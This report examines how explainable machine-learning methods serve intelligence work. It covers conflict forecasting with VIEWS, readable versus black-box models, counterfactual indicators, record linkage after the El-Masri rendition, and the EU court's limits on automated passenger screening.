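VIEWS learns from records of past violence and from data on economies, societies, climate, geography and political institutions. An earlier version used more than 250 variables covering over 30 years, according to OECD OPSI, an observatory of innovation in government. The software first transforms many of these variables. Its published documentation lists, for example, decay functions, which make a battle count for less as time passes, and lags that bring in violence from neighbouring areas. Groups of variables feed separate sub-models, and the system combines their forecasts into one (an ensemble).

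Each month VIEWS forecasts, for each of the next 36 months, how many people will die in state-based conflict, meaning fighting in which at least one side is a government. It also gives the probability that deaths will pass certain thresholds, as PRIO explains. The forecasts VIEWS released in May 2026 covered the whole world by country, and Africa and the Middle East in grid cells about 55 kilometres across.

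Anyone can download the code and forecasts for VIEWS, but it is still a black box because nobody can follow hundreds of variables through a set of machine-learning models. COMPAS, the court program, is probably readable, but it is secret.

### How accurate the forecasts are

VIEWS correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023, according to PRIO (2025). Because wars tend to last, copying the previous year's list might have worked nearly as well, but PRIO doesn't give that comparison. Death tolls are harder to forecast than rankings. In late 2025 the system projected 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine for 2026, less than half the 59,600 already recorded for 2025. PRIO notes that the forecasts tend to be too low. They can also change quickly, as when the projection for Sudan more than doubled in a month.

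A contest run by the VIEWS team provides a tougher comparison. Researchers from 13 institutions forecast deaths for July 2024 to June 2025, giving a range of possible values with probabilities instead of a single number. PRIO reported that, as of February 2025, a simple benchmark called Conflictology led for both countries and grid cells. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) explains that, for countries, Conflictology uses the past 12 months' death tolls as the forecast. A country with 30 deaths in each of three months and none in the other nine would get a 25 per cent chance of 30 deaths.

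That was an interim result, and one entrant reports a better one in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025). Its models, built from many decision trees, beat the benchmarks on almost every measure, though by tiny margins. Most places have no deaths in most months, so any sensible model scores well nearly everywhere. A simulation in the same study suggests that tiny differences in score can reflect sizeable differences in forecast quality.

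All these systems struggle to forecast sudden outbreaks, the events intelligence customers most want to hear about. Schincariol (2026), in *The geometry of conflict*, compared VIEWS with a simpler model and found that both forecast too few deaths where violence more than tripled. About 10 per cent of deaths occurred outside the zones of recent fighting, where the simpler model can't forecast any. False alarms are common too. The World Resources Institute, in *Conflict Forecast* (2024), warns users of another public tool that half the tool's predictions of conflict are wrong.

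### Explaining a forecast with a simpler model

The developers of VIEWS explain its forecasts with what they call surrogate models. Each surrogate is a line or curve fitted to predict the main system's forecast from a single variable. The developers have fitted surrogates for a country's history of conflict, conflict in neighbouring countries, infant mortality, population and the level of liberal democracy. In one example, conflict history accounted for 91.5 per cent of the variation in the forecasts. The developers warn that such results are "statements about the model, not the real world".

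The results for different variables don't add up to the full forecast, because the variables are correlated. A country with a long war is likely to also have high infant mortality, so both surrogates give it a high figure partly for the same reason.

The 91.5 per cent is also less reassuring than it looks, because it covers all countries together, and most of them are either peaceful and likely to stay so or already at war. If VIEWS forecast heavy fighting in a country that had been quiet for decades, the conflict-history surrogate would show almost no deaths there. A customer would want that difference explained, and the surrogate can't explain it. But an analyst could list the countries where the forecast and the surrogate differ most, to find forecasts that need a closer look.

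ACLED's *CAST methodology* describes another such system, built on boosted decision trees. Schincariol notes that its users can see which variables drove each forecast. Canada's defence department wants machine-generated explanations along with conflict forecasts. Its contest, IDEaS's *Fast forward*, offers a first prize of 150,000 dollars for the best combination of the two. PRIO reports that ten teams took part and that the contest was due to end in 2026.

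### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued for readable models wherever the stakes are high, because post-hoc explanations of black boxes are inherently unfaithful. An explanation that reproduced everything the model computed would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must differ from the model somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases, a user can't tell whether the case at hand is one of the other 10 per cent.

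Rudin also denied that accurate answers require accepting this. On tables with meaningful columns, simple methods such as logistic regression or a short list of rules often do as well as neural networks. One of Rudin's examples is a rule list that predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from a county in Florida.

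The reason this is possible, Rudin suggested, is that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well. Statisticians call these models the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If *E*(*f*) is the error of model *f* and *E** is the lowest error any model achieves, the set contains every model for which:

*E*(*f*) ≤ *E** + *ε*

Here *ε* is a small loss of accuracy that the user will accept. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read, but finding it may take months of work with specialists.

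DARPA's researchers had started from the opposite assumption, that more accurate models are harder to explain. Rudin's critics can also answer her first argument. A simplified account can leave things out and still be true, and Jacovi and Goldberg had proposed judging whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. Some partial statements about a black box are exactly true. For example, anyone can change one input, run the model again and report the new forecast correctly. Rudin's argument therefore counts heavily against surrogates, which imitate a model, but much less against counterfactual explanations.

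### Readable models on conflict data

Conflict data are a fair test of Rudin's claim because they come as tables with meaningful columns. Conflictology, which is about as readable as a forecast can be, led the VIEWS contest at the interim stage.

Schincariol's model, ShapeFinder, is more elaborate but uses only past deaths. It treats the last 12 months of killing in a conflict zone as a three-dimensional shape whose axes are longitude, latitude and time. It then searches the records since 1989 for similar shapes. It measures similarity by the least work needed to turn one shape into the other, as if the deaths were piles of earth to be moved. Finally, it groups the matches by what happened next and takes the average of the largest group as its forecast. For the Kenya–Somalia border in 2022, the closest matches included episodes in Algeria, Egypt and the Mali–Niger border area. An analyst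 who knew those conflicts could judge whether the comparison made sense.

ShapeFinder was more accurate than VIEWS in over 62 per cent of about 6,000 comparisons from 2022 and 2023, though often only slightly. On the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023, seven grid cells each had more than seven deaths. VIEWS forecast 19 such cells and ShapeFinder forecast eight. But Schincariol used an older version of VIEWS tuned for forecasts up to 36 months ahead, while ShapeFinder forecast only six months ahead.

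ShapeFinder also shows how a readable model can become harder to read. Schincariol concedes that people struggle to judge whether two three-dimensional shapes are alike, especially on a flat page. They can still trace which past cases produced the forecast, but they largely have to trust the software to have picked similar ones.

A model that uses only past violence can forecast well, but it isn't necessarily simple. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes one that fits smooth trends to earlier conflict. Over 36 months, only the best VIEWS ensemble did better, and only marginally. Given one grid cell with conflict and one without, the model would rank the first higher about 93 per cent of the time. But like the launcher detector, a forecasting model can rank cases well and still raise mostly false alarms. This model's average precision was only 0.27, which means roughly that about a quarter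 of the flagged cells saw conflict, averaged over different alarm thresholds.

More complex models may still forecast better. Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, report substantially higher accuracy than VIEWS and several other methods for forecasts up to 12 months ahead. Their model is partly readable. It multiplies each variable by a number called a gate, and training pushes the gates of unhelpful variables towards zero, so a person can see which variables the model kept. A small neural network then combines those variables in ways that are hard to follow. The researchers found that recent violence and its spread from nearby areas mattered most, while slow-changing features of a country added little to short-range forecasts.

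Those findings give reasons both for and against using a readable model. If a few variables account for most of the predictive accuracy, a readable model that uses them should lose little. But Iacus and colleagues got their better results from a network. In *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted*, Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre argue that complex models and ensembles are probably picking up a real signal that theorists can't yet describe. A model limited to relationships people already understand would miss that signal.

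For wars already under way, readable models seem to be nearly as accurate as less readable ones. None of these comparisons tests a fully readable model against the current version of VIEWS, so the exact difference in accuracy is unknown. Neither kind of model predicts new wars well, so a service would lose little accuracy there by choosing a model that its analysts can question.

### Readable models for images

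Image models are harder to make readable, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Developers have tried to do so by building recognisable parts into the models.

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues (2019) described a prototype network. During training, it stores small patches of the training pictures as typical examples of each class. It then compares each new image with these patches and adds up the weighted similarities to get a score for each class. A launcher detector of this kind might show the analyst that part of the vehicle resembles a launch tube in a training picture, with a similarity of 0.8, and how much that resemblance added to the score.

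A concept model first predicts features that people have named, then decides from those features alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. For the launcher, the named features might be "four or more axles", "launch tube" and "longer than 15 metres". An analyst who saw that the "tube" was a stack of logs could switch that feature off and see how the score changed. In the paper's test on knee X-rays, correcting just two features cut the model's typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade.

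Both teams tested their models on photographs of 200 bird species. The experiments differed in their details, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Readable model | Accuracy | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, built on the VGG-19 network | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| Prototypes, built on the ResNet-152 network | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Concepts, both stages trained together | 80.1% | 82.5% |
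| Concepts, stages trained separately | 76.0% | 82.5% |

The concept models' loss of accuracy ranged from nothing to six and a half percentage points. On the knee X-rays, they were at least as accurate as the ordinary network. When the researchers changed the backgrounds of the bird pictures, the concept models got about half of them wrong, against 63 per cent for the ordinary network. Radar models often recognise the ground instead of the tank, so a service might accept losing two points on familiar images in return for fewer errors when the background changes.

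However, people have to label the features before the model can be trained. The bird model used 112 features, and an intelligence service would need imagery analysts to label thousands of pictures. They would have to do this again when an adversary introduced a vehicle with new features.

These designs are also less readable than they look. A prototype network shows which two patches it matched but not what they have in common. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found that traces of JPEG compression, which a person would hardly notice, could distort the network's comparisons. Concept models have a similar weakness. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found that the predicted features often did not correspond to the matching parts of the picture. A number labeled "launch tube" might therefore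 really reflect the clearing. Their evidence came partly from heat maps, which also have faults.

### Misreading a readable model

A fully transparent model can still mislead its users. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some saw the whole formula, while others saw only the model's answer. People who saw a short formula were better at predicting the model's answers but no better at using them. When the model was badly wrong about an unusual flat, people who saw the formula were worse at correcting it, perhaps because the extra numbers distracted them.

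The experiment tested ordinary people on house prices, so it is weak evidence of how a trained analyst would use a formula that forecasts war. Analysts may also mistake a predictor for a cause. Someone who reads that high infant mortality raises a forecast may conclude that it causes wars, when it may only be a sign of a weak state. The same mistake is possible with a surrogate for a black box, but a readable model may make it more likely because its formula actually produced the forecast.

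### Counterfactuals and the search for the smallest change

Whichever kind of model their service chooses, ODNI asks analysts in ICD 203 to name, where appropriate, indicators that would change their judgments or their uncertainty, and indicators that would make an alternative more or less likely. If analysts judge that a neighbouring state will probably attack, for example, their report should tell the customer what to watch for.

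A counterfactual explanation looks like a ready-made answer, since it names the smallest change that would have altered the forecast. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell set out the method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018). They had people such as rejected loan applicants in mind, who might learn that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. To find such a statement, software searches for an altered input *x′* that minimises:

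*λ*(*F*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

*F*(*x′*) is the model's output for the altered input, and *y′* is the output the user wants, so the first part of the formula penalises the gap between them. The second part, *d*, measures how far the altered input is from the real one, *x*. The constant *λ* sets the weight of the first part, and the software raises it until the model's output is close enough to *y′*.

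Wachter and colleagues measured distance by dividing the change in each variable by how much that variable normally varies, then adding up the results. Adding up the changes favours altering only a few variables, which makes the result easier to read. The changes should also be feasible. A government cannot undo last year's battles or halve infant mortality by next month. A user also needs several different answers, because the smallest change may never happen. In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) therefore added a reward for variety.

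### A worked example with troop trains

A toy model makes the method easier to follow. Suppose a service forecasts the risk that a neighbour will attack within a month, using three things it can observe:

log-odds of attack = −2 + 0.5 × (troop trains per week) + 1 (if the neighbour calls up its reserves) − 0.8 (if talks are open)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of an attack and the chance of no attack. The software converts them to a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). This week there are four trains, a call-up and no open talks, so the log-odds are −2 + 2 + 1 = 1 and the risk is 73 per cent. The table shows how single changes would affect the risk, with the ICD 203 term for each probability.

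| Situation | Log-odds | Risk | ICD 203 term |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 1.0 | 73% | Likely |
| Talks open | 0.2 | 55% | Between "roughly even chance" and "likely" |
| The neighbour cancels the call-up | 0 | 50% | Roughly even chance |
| Trains fall to one a week | −0.5 | 38% | Unlikely |
| Trains rise to five a week | 1.5 | 82% | Very likely |

The last row is easy to forget because counterfactual methods were first developed for cases where people wanted a better result. A warning analyst also needs to know which changes would make things worse. Here, one extra train would change the wording of the report, while changing it in the other direction would take much more.

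Which change is "smallest" depends on the values someone chooses for *λ* and the distances. Suppose the target is a risk of 40 per cent, and each train and each political step counts as a distance of 1. With *λ* = 100, cancelling the call-up scores 100 × (0.50 − 0.40)² + 1 = 2.00, the lowest total, although it misses the target by ten points. With *λ* = 1,000, the same change scores 11, and the best change is to cancel the call-up and run one train fewer, which scores 2.5 and brings the risk to 38 per cent. If the analyst then decides that governments seldom reverse political steps and counts each step as a distance of 3, the best change is to run three trains fewer.

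Rudin's point that many models can be equally good raises a further difficulty. Another model might fit the past just as well with a weight of 0.375 for each train and 1.5 for the call-up, and it would give the same 73 per cent today. In that model, cancelling the call-up would lower the risk to 38 per cent, while a fall to one train would lower it only to 47. Analysts would therefore look for different signs of relief depending on which model they used. A service could guard against this by building several good models and trusting only the indicators that matter in all of them.

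### Changing the forecast without changing the world

The main objection to using counterfactuals as indicators is that they describe the model rather than the world. The forecast would certainly fall to 55 per cent if talks opened, but opening talks might not make an attack less likely. The model learned its weight of −0.8 for talks from past crises, in which governments may have opened talks because they had already decided against war. A customer who read the counterfactual as advice and pressed for talks might gain nothing. Similarly, if the trains are only a sign of a decision to attack, blowing up a railway bridge would do little good, since the troops could go by road.

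*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) raises a similar doubt about past violence, the strongest predictor in the field. Past violence may predict future violence partly for reasons unrelated to the usual theories, such as the idea that wars perpetuate themselves or spread across borders.

A counterfactual also changes one input and holds the others fixed, while in the world several often change together. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021) made this criticism in *Algorithmic Recourse* and argued that advice on what to do requires a causal model. In the example, a neighbour that cancelled its call-up would probably stop most of its troop trains as well. If they fell to one a week, the risk would be 18 per cent, not 50.

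An adversary can also fake an indicator. Suppose the neighbour still intends to attack but offers talks and hides three of its four weekly trains by moving the troops at night in goods wagons. The log-odds fall to −1.3 and the forecast to 21 per cent, although the danger is the same. On 15 February 2022 Russia announced that some of its troops near Ukraine were returning to base, and nine days later it invaded. The training data offer little protection against this. If a state that plans to attack is as likely to offer talks as one that doesn't, the offer is not evidence and its weight should be zero, even if the model learned a different weight from crises in which such offers were more sincere.

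### Using counterfactuals as a watch list

Defenders of the method can accept all this and reply that an indicator doesn't have to be a cause. Sailors watch for a falling barometer even though it doesn't cause the storm. Under ICD 203, analysts should identify indicators that would alter a judgment if detected, and a good sign of the neighbour's intentions qualifies even if it has no effect on them. The counterfactuals give the service a list of things to watch, with a rough idea of how much each would matter.

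On this view, the service should use the list to direct collection. If a fall to one train would change the forecast most, the service has good reason to make sure analysts can count trains at night. The list can also expose a gap, for example if the forecast depends heavily on a call-up that nobody can confirm.

Analysts would still have to add what the model lacks, most usefully how hard each sign would be to fake. An offer of talks is easy to fake, but sending thousands of reservists home is harder because it is expensive and their families and employers would notice. An analyst might therefore rank a cancelled call-up above a drop in rail traffic, although the toy model ranks them in the opposite order. Analysts should present the result to the customer as their own judgment, and should not say that an attack will become unlikely once the trains stop.

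The method also depends on the model's inputs. VIEWS would make a poor source of indicators for next month, because its forecasts depend mostly on past deaths. "The forecast would be lower if fewer people had died" is true but gives a customer nothing to watch except the violence itself. Infant mortality and population change too slowly to help. A service that wants to use counterfactuals as early signs would have to build its model on things it can observe changing within weeks, such as call-ups, fuel deliveries or field hospitals. Such a model might be less accurate than VIEWS on average but still more useful for warning.

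A service can test a watch list on past crises. For each known attack or false alarm, it would take the indicators the model would have produced a month earlier and check whether they moved in the right direction in time. The test would rest on few cases, because wars between states are rare, but it would still show which signs were absent before real attacks or present before false alarms. Analysts could drop those signs from the list.

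## Explaining why two records were linked to one person

On 31 December 2003, Macedonian border police stopped Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen travelling by bus from Ulm, because they suspected that his passport was forged. Macedonian agents held him in a Skopje hotel for 23 days and then handed him to the CIA, which flew him to a secret prison in Afghanistan and kept him there for four months. In *El-Masri v. The Former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found his account proved beyond reasonable doubt. *CIA documents reveal details about renditioned German* (Knight, 2016) reported that the court ordered Macedonia to pay him 60,000 euros.

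The CIA had confused El-Masri with someone else, partly because of his name. In the CIA Inspector General's *The Rendition and Detention of German Citizen Khalid al-Masri* (2007), an officer recalled that staff in the agency's Bin Laden unit at first took him for someone who used the alias Khalid al-Masri. The agency has redacted that person's identity, so it is unclear whether staff had in mind the Khalid al Masri who, according to the 9/11 Commission, met two of the 11 September plotters on a German train. JURIST's *German citizen wrongly held in Kabul until Rice release order* (2005) reported that El-Masri's name resembled one on an international watch list.

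Knight writes that police arrested him "only because" he shared a suspect's name, but other records give further reasons. The border police doubted his passport partly because he was born in Kuwait and claimed German citizenship. The CIA Inspector General found that the agency also relied on supposed connections to an al-Qaeda operative in Sudan, which were tenuous and circumstantial.

The unredacted text of that report does not mention automated matching or suggest that a machine-learning model was involved. People made the mistake and then failed to check it. El-Masri's passport lay in an unopened box on an officer's desk until early March 2004, when CIA experts examined it and found it genuine.

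### How software links records

Software can make the same kind of mistake on a much larger scale. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records refer to the same person, organisation or thing, and services have too many records to do it by hand.

The software first chooses which pairs of records to compare, because comparing every record in one list of a million with every record in another would take a trillion comparisons. *A Survey of Blocking and Filtering Techniques for Entity Resolution* (Papadakis, Skoutas and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual solution, called blocking, which limits comparison to pairs that are more likely to match, such as those with the same year of birth. If a watch list gives the wrong year, the software may never compare the right pair, in which case it produces no score to explain.

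For each remaining pair, the software compares the fields one by one. It may allow for near matches such as Khaled and Khalid. It then combines the results into a score and groups the linked records into clusters, each of which should represent one person.

### Weights that explain the score

The best-known scoring method is readable. According to *A Primer on the Data Cleaning Pipeline* (2023), Fellegi and Sunter published it in 1969, building on an algorithm that Newcombe and colleagues had proposed ten years earlier. It sorts pairs of records into links, non-links and possible links, which people have to review. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) explains that Fellegi and Sunter proved that their method minimizes the number of pairs classed as possible links for any chosen rates of error.

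The method uses two probabilities for each field. The first, *m*, is the chance of a particular result, such as agreement on surname, when both records belong to the same person. The second, *u*, is the chance of that result when they belong to different people. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to record-linkage software from the UK Ministry of Justice, describes *m* as a measure of data quality and *u* as a measure of coincidence. The odds of a true match are:

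odds = prior odds × (*m*₁/*u*₁) × (*m*₂/*u*₂) × …

Suppose a service compares a traveller with an entry on a watch list. The surnames and dates of birth agree, but the passport numbers don't. Passport numbers differ in 20 per cent of true matches and in almost all pairs of records that belong to different people. The last column gives each field's weight, the base-2 logarithm of *m*/*u*.

| Evidence | *m* | *u* | Odds multiplied by | Weight |
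|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | – | – | 1/10,000,000 | −23.25 |
| Surname agrees | 0.9 | 0.001 | 900 | +9.81 |
| Date of birth agrees | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 9,500 | +13.21 |
| Passport number disagrees | 0.2 | about 1 | 0.2 | −2.32 |
| Total | | | 0.171 | −2.55 |

Odds of 0.171 mean a probability of 0.171/1.171, or about 15 per cent. Two striking agreements are not enough to make a match likely, because true matches, like launchers, are rare.

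The weights also explain the link, since they add up to the total and each extra point doubles the odds of a match. An analyst can see that the date of birth contributed most and the passport counted against it. Splink's *waterfall_chart* displays the weights as bars, one for each field. Real World Data Science (2023) describes this explainability as an important benefit of the method, which the US Census Bureau and the UK's Office for National Statistics have used.

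A faithful explanation of this kind can still rest on wrong numbers, but the analyst can question each of them:

- Clerks sometimes enter 1 January when they don't know a date of birth. If both records give that date, and one in 200 pairs of different people share it, the chance of a match falls from 15 per cent to 0.3 per cent.
- People renew passports, which is why a disagreement counts for so little. But if the same country issued both passports and both are still valid, perhaps only one true match in 100 would disagree. The chance would then be below 1 per cent.
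- If the service had reason to set the prior odds at one in a million instead of one in ten million, the chance would be 63 per cent.

The method assumes that fields are independent, although relatives often share both a surname and a home town. The chart would not reveal the resulting error, because each bar would look reasonable by itself. Suppose two records with the same surname and date of birth also share a home town. Home towns agree in 80 per cent of true matches and 0.1 per cent of other pairs, so the model would multiply the odds of a match by 800 and report a 99 per cent chance. But if 5 per cent of pairs of different people with the same surname and date of birth also share a home town, the correct multiplier is 16 and the chance is 73 per cent.

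### Explaining neural matchers

Someone has to choose which fields a Fellegi-Sunter model compares and define what counts as agreement. Neural matchers, including large language models, can compare loosely structured text, such as descriptions of a person in two reports, but they are black boxes. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) note in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* that matchers based on deep learning can be right for the wrong reasons.

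*LEMON* (2021) adapts LIME, the method that fits a simple formula to altered inputs, to record matching. A surname may matter only because the other record contains it too, so hiding it in both records at once can give a misleading result. Hiding words also does little to explain why two records failed to match, since the cause may be a detail missing from one of them. LEMON therefore replaces details as well as hiding them. In its developers' tests, which included human subjects, its explanations were more faithful to the matcher than those of earlier methods and gave people a better understanding of what would change the matcher's answer, but it took longer to run.

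CERTA tests a match using values from real records. Suppose a matcher has linked a traveller to a watch-list entry. CERTA finds other travellers whom the matcher does not link to that entry and copies their details into the first traveller's record, field by field, until the matcher's answer changes. If the answer changes 100 times and the date of birth is among the copied fields in 80 of those cases, the date of birth has a "probability of necessity" of 0.8. If copying the surname alone changes the answer in 10 of 50 attempts, the surname has a "probability of sufficiency" of 0.2.

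MINUN produces a counterfactual explanation by looking for the shortest series of insertions, deletions and replacements that reverses the answer. If changing one digit in a birth year would break the link, an analyst who knows this has good reason to check that digit in the original document.

A language model can also explain its own match. Teofili and colleagues tested this with three models and ten datasets. They asked each model to score the importance of every field or word, and to alter the records so that its answer would change. They then checked whether hiding the high-scoring fields or words affected the model's performance, and whether the altered records reversed its answer. They also varied the prompt, for example by adding ten worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning.

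The models' explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful, and the details listed as important in them often differed from those that changed the answer. When the researchers asked the models how they had arrived at the scores, the procedures given in the responses were largely inconsistent from one model to another.

LEMON, CERTA and MINUN gave much more trustworthy explanations, but they have to run the matcher again for every altered pair, which is very expensive with a large language model. Teofili and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches in a method called Ellmer, which collects the details the model names under several prompts and tests mainly those. Its explanations were about as good as those of the slower methods, at as little as a tenth of the cost. For an intelligence service, this suggests treating a model's stated reasons as a list of things to test.

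### Predicted links in a knowledge graph

Once software has decided which records belong to whom, a service can connect people to places, companies and one another in a knowledge graph. The graph might contain the facts that one person rented a flat and that another owns it. Software can also predict links that nobody has recorded, for example that two people know each other. One simple design gives every person, thing and relation a list of numbers, and adjusts the lists during training so that recorded facts roughly satisfy:

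first item + relation ≈ second item

The model rates a link as more likely when the gap between the two sides is smaller. Analysts can't interpret the numbers, so developers explain a prediction by showing either a path or the facts that most influenced it.

A path is a chain of recorded facts that connects the two people, such as renting from the same landlord. An analyst can check whether these facts are true, but even true facts may be weak evidence. A landlord with 400 tenants connects 79,800 pairs of people, most of whom have probably never met, so the analyst needs to see how many other people the same path would connect.

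To find influential facts, a tester deletes a recorded fact, retrains the model and measures how far the prediction falls. The same test can check whether a path is faithful. Suppose a model scores the claim that two men know each other at 0.88, and the software displays the path through their landlord. If the score is still 0.87 after the tester deletes the leases and retrains the model, the path was not needed for the prediction. If deleting a phone call to a third man lowers the score to 0.35, the call mattered much more. If two calls were each enough to support the prediction, like the two sentences about timber, the tester would have to delete both. Retraining a large graph model for every fact is slow, so developers often estimate the effect instead. Those estimates also need testing.

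### When a chain joins two different people

Good explanations of individual links may not reveal that a cluster of records is wrong. Teofili and colleagues studied pairs of records from two lists, each almost free of duplicates. But when a service combines many lists, its software may link record A to record B, and B to C, then merge all three without ever comparing A with C. The following records are invented.

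| Record | Source | Name | Born | Passport | Phone | Address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Airline booking | Yusuf Haddad | 4 May 1981 | D417 | 0142 | – |
| B | Seized address book | Y. Haddad | – | – | 0142 | 8 Mill Street |
| C | Partner's watch list | Yousef Haddad | 19 November 1968 | L902 | – | 8 Mill Street |

Records A and B share a phone number, while B and C share an address. Each link has a sensible explanation, and nothing in B conflicts with A or C. But A and C may be a nephew and an uncle who once lived in the same house. With the probabilities from the earlier example, their surnames would multiply the odds that they are the same man by 900, their different birth dates by 0.05 and their different passports by 0.2. Starting odds of one in ten million would rise only to about one in a million. Nobody would see those odds, because blocking on phone numbers and addresses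 would never pair A with C for comparison.

Long chains are risky even when each link is fairly reliable. If each link has a 90 per cent chance of being right and errors are independent, every link will be right in 81 per cent of two-link chains but only 35 per cent of ten-link chains. A record with few details is especially risky to include because it can fit many people.

To catch such a mistake, an analyst needs to see the links between the records as well as the merged profile. The display should highlight the weakest link and show how the cluster would change without it. In this case, removing the link between B and C would separate the traveller from the watch list. In a cluster with many cross-links, removing one might change nothing, which is more reassuring.

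The analyst also needs to see conflicting fields side by side, here two birth dates and two passport numbers. A merged profile that displays only the most recent value in each field would hide these conflicts. After forming a cluster, software can check every pair of records in it for conflicts. This takes little computation, since a cluster of 20 records has only 190 pairs.

Finally, the analyst needs to know where each record came from. If the partner service took the Mill Street address from the same seized address book, the agreement between B and C is one piece of information counted twice.

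A service could prevent chaining by merging records only when every pair in the cluster matches, but this would split some people's records between two identities. A woman who marries may have one record with her old name and passport and another with her new ones. The two records look different when compared directly, but a marriage certificate that gives both names is good evidence that they belong together. Sending conflicts to an analyst is therefore safer than automatically breaking up every cluster that contains one.

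### Undoing a merge

An analyst can undo a merge only if the system has kept the original records. If the software has overwritten A, B and C with one profile, nobody can tell which birth date came from which source. A safer design leaves the records unchanged and stores each link separately, with its score, explanation, model version and the name of anyone who approved it. To separate the two Haddads, the analyst would delete the link between B and C and have the software rebuild the clusters. The system should also store the decision that A and C are different people, or it may merge them again the next time it runs.

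Anything derived from the false merge needs correcting too. The service would have to recalculate risk scores and predicted links, find the reports that relied on the merged profile, and notify every partner that received the profile. To do this, it needs a log of where the profile was used and sent.

A person can remain in detention even after the record is corrected. By mid-March 2004 CIA headquarters had concluded that it had no grounds to detain El-Masri, but the agency held him until late May. The CIA Inspector General attributed the delay partly to disputes within the agency and partly to senior managers' wish to return him without telling the German government.

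## European passenger screening and the right to contest a match

Unlike Khaled El-Masri, who could not challenge the CIA's mistake from inside its prison, air passengers in the European Union have a legal right to challenge a false match. European courts have had to decide what the authorities must explain so that passengers can use that right.

### From booking to border check

Under the EU's Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive of 2016, airlines send national authorities the details of each booking on flights into and out of the EU and on some flights within it. These include the route, payment method, luggage and contact information. The data reach a country's Passenger Information Unit 24 to 48 hours before departure, according to a review of the system by the European Commission (2020).

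The unit's software compares the bookings with databases, such as national watch lists, and with preset criteria that staff derive from investigations and intelligence. One set of criteria might pick out passengers on a known drug route who paid cash for last-minute tickets. Another might pick out people whose luggage doesn't suit the length of their stay.

Staff must review every match before the unit passes it on. The recipients are mainly police and customs, but many countries also list their intelligence services, including military ones. These services may use the data only against terrorism and serious crime, but four countries had passed laws allowing wider use for national security.

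The Commission's review and a German parliamentary paper, the Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025*, show how much the human review removes:

| Period | Flagged by software | Passed on after review | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2018 | 0.25% of passengers | 0.04% | 16% |
| EU, 2019 | 0.59% of passengers | 0.11% | 19% |
| Germany, 2024 (databases only) | 207,409 matches | about 90,000 | 43% |

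At the 2019 rates, the software would flag 5,900 of every million passengers, and reviewers would forward 1,100 of those. Many of the false matches are probably between people who share a name, which is the example the Commission gives. The German rate may be higher because it excludes matches with preset criteria.

A match that passes review is still only a reason to look further. heise's *BKA*, a news article on the German figures, reports that there were 1,525 arrests in 2024 and that there is no evaluation of what followed from 67,059 matches for wanted objects.

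### The 2022 judgment on self-learning systems

A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's law on passenger data, and the country's constitutional court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022), which found that screening everyone who flies is a serious interference with privacy. The court upheld the EU directive behind the law, but only by reading it narrowly.

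Error rates were central to the court's reasoning. It noted that at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. (The Commission's percentages imply slightly fewer for 2019.) The court concluded that the system's suitability depends essentially on the human review working properly, but it did not find the software useless, because the screening had identified some dangerous passengers.

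The court then limited what the software may do. Units may compare bookings only with databases of people or objects that are wanted or under alert, and may not mine the wider holdings of intelligence agencies. Staff must regularly review the criteria, which must take account of facts in a passenger's favour as well as suspicious ones.

The court held that the directive's term "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review. It also reasoned that if nobody can understand why a program produced a match, the reviewer has nothing to review and the passenger may lose the right to an effective remedy, particularly when trying to show that the match was discriminatory.

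The two arguments don't cover the same systems. Suppose a unit trains a neural network on past cases, tests it, and then freezes its weights. The network can no longer change its criteria, so the first argument arguably allows it. But a frozen network is as opaque as one that keeps learning, so the second argument counts against it. A short list of rules that software learns from data and a person then approves, like the one Rudin built to predict rearrest, should satisfy both. The judgment is best read as a clear ban on systems that change their own criteria and a strong warning about any model that nobody can explain.

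### Who must be able to see what

The court set different requirements for different people:

| Audience | What they must be able to see or understand | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer | Clear, objective criteria for checking whether a match is real and free of discrimination | None stated |
| The person, before going to court | How the criteria and programs work, well enough to decide whether to sue | Authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves |
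| The person, in court | All the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs apply them | Authorities may withhold them if state security is at risk |
| The judge | The same material | None stated |
| The data protection officer | All the data the unit processes, and the criteria and databases it uses | None stated |

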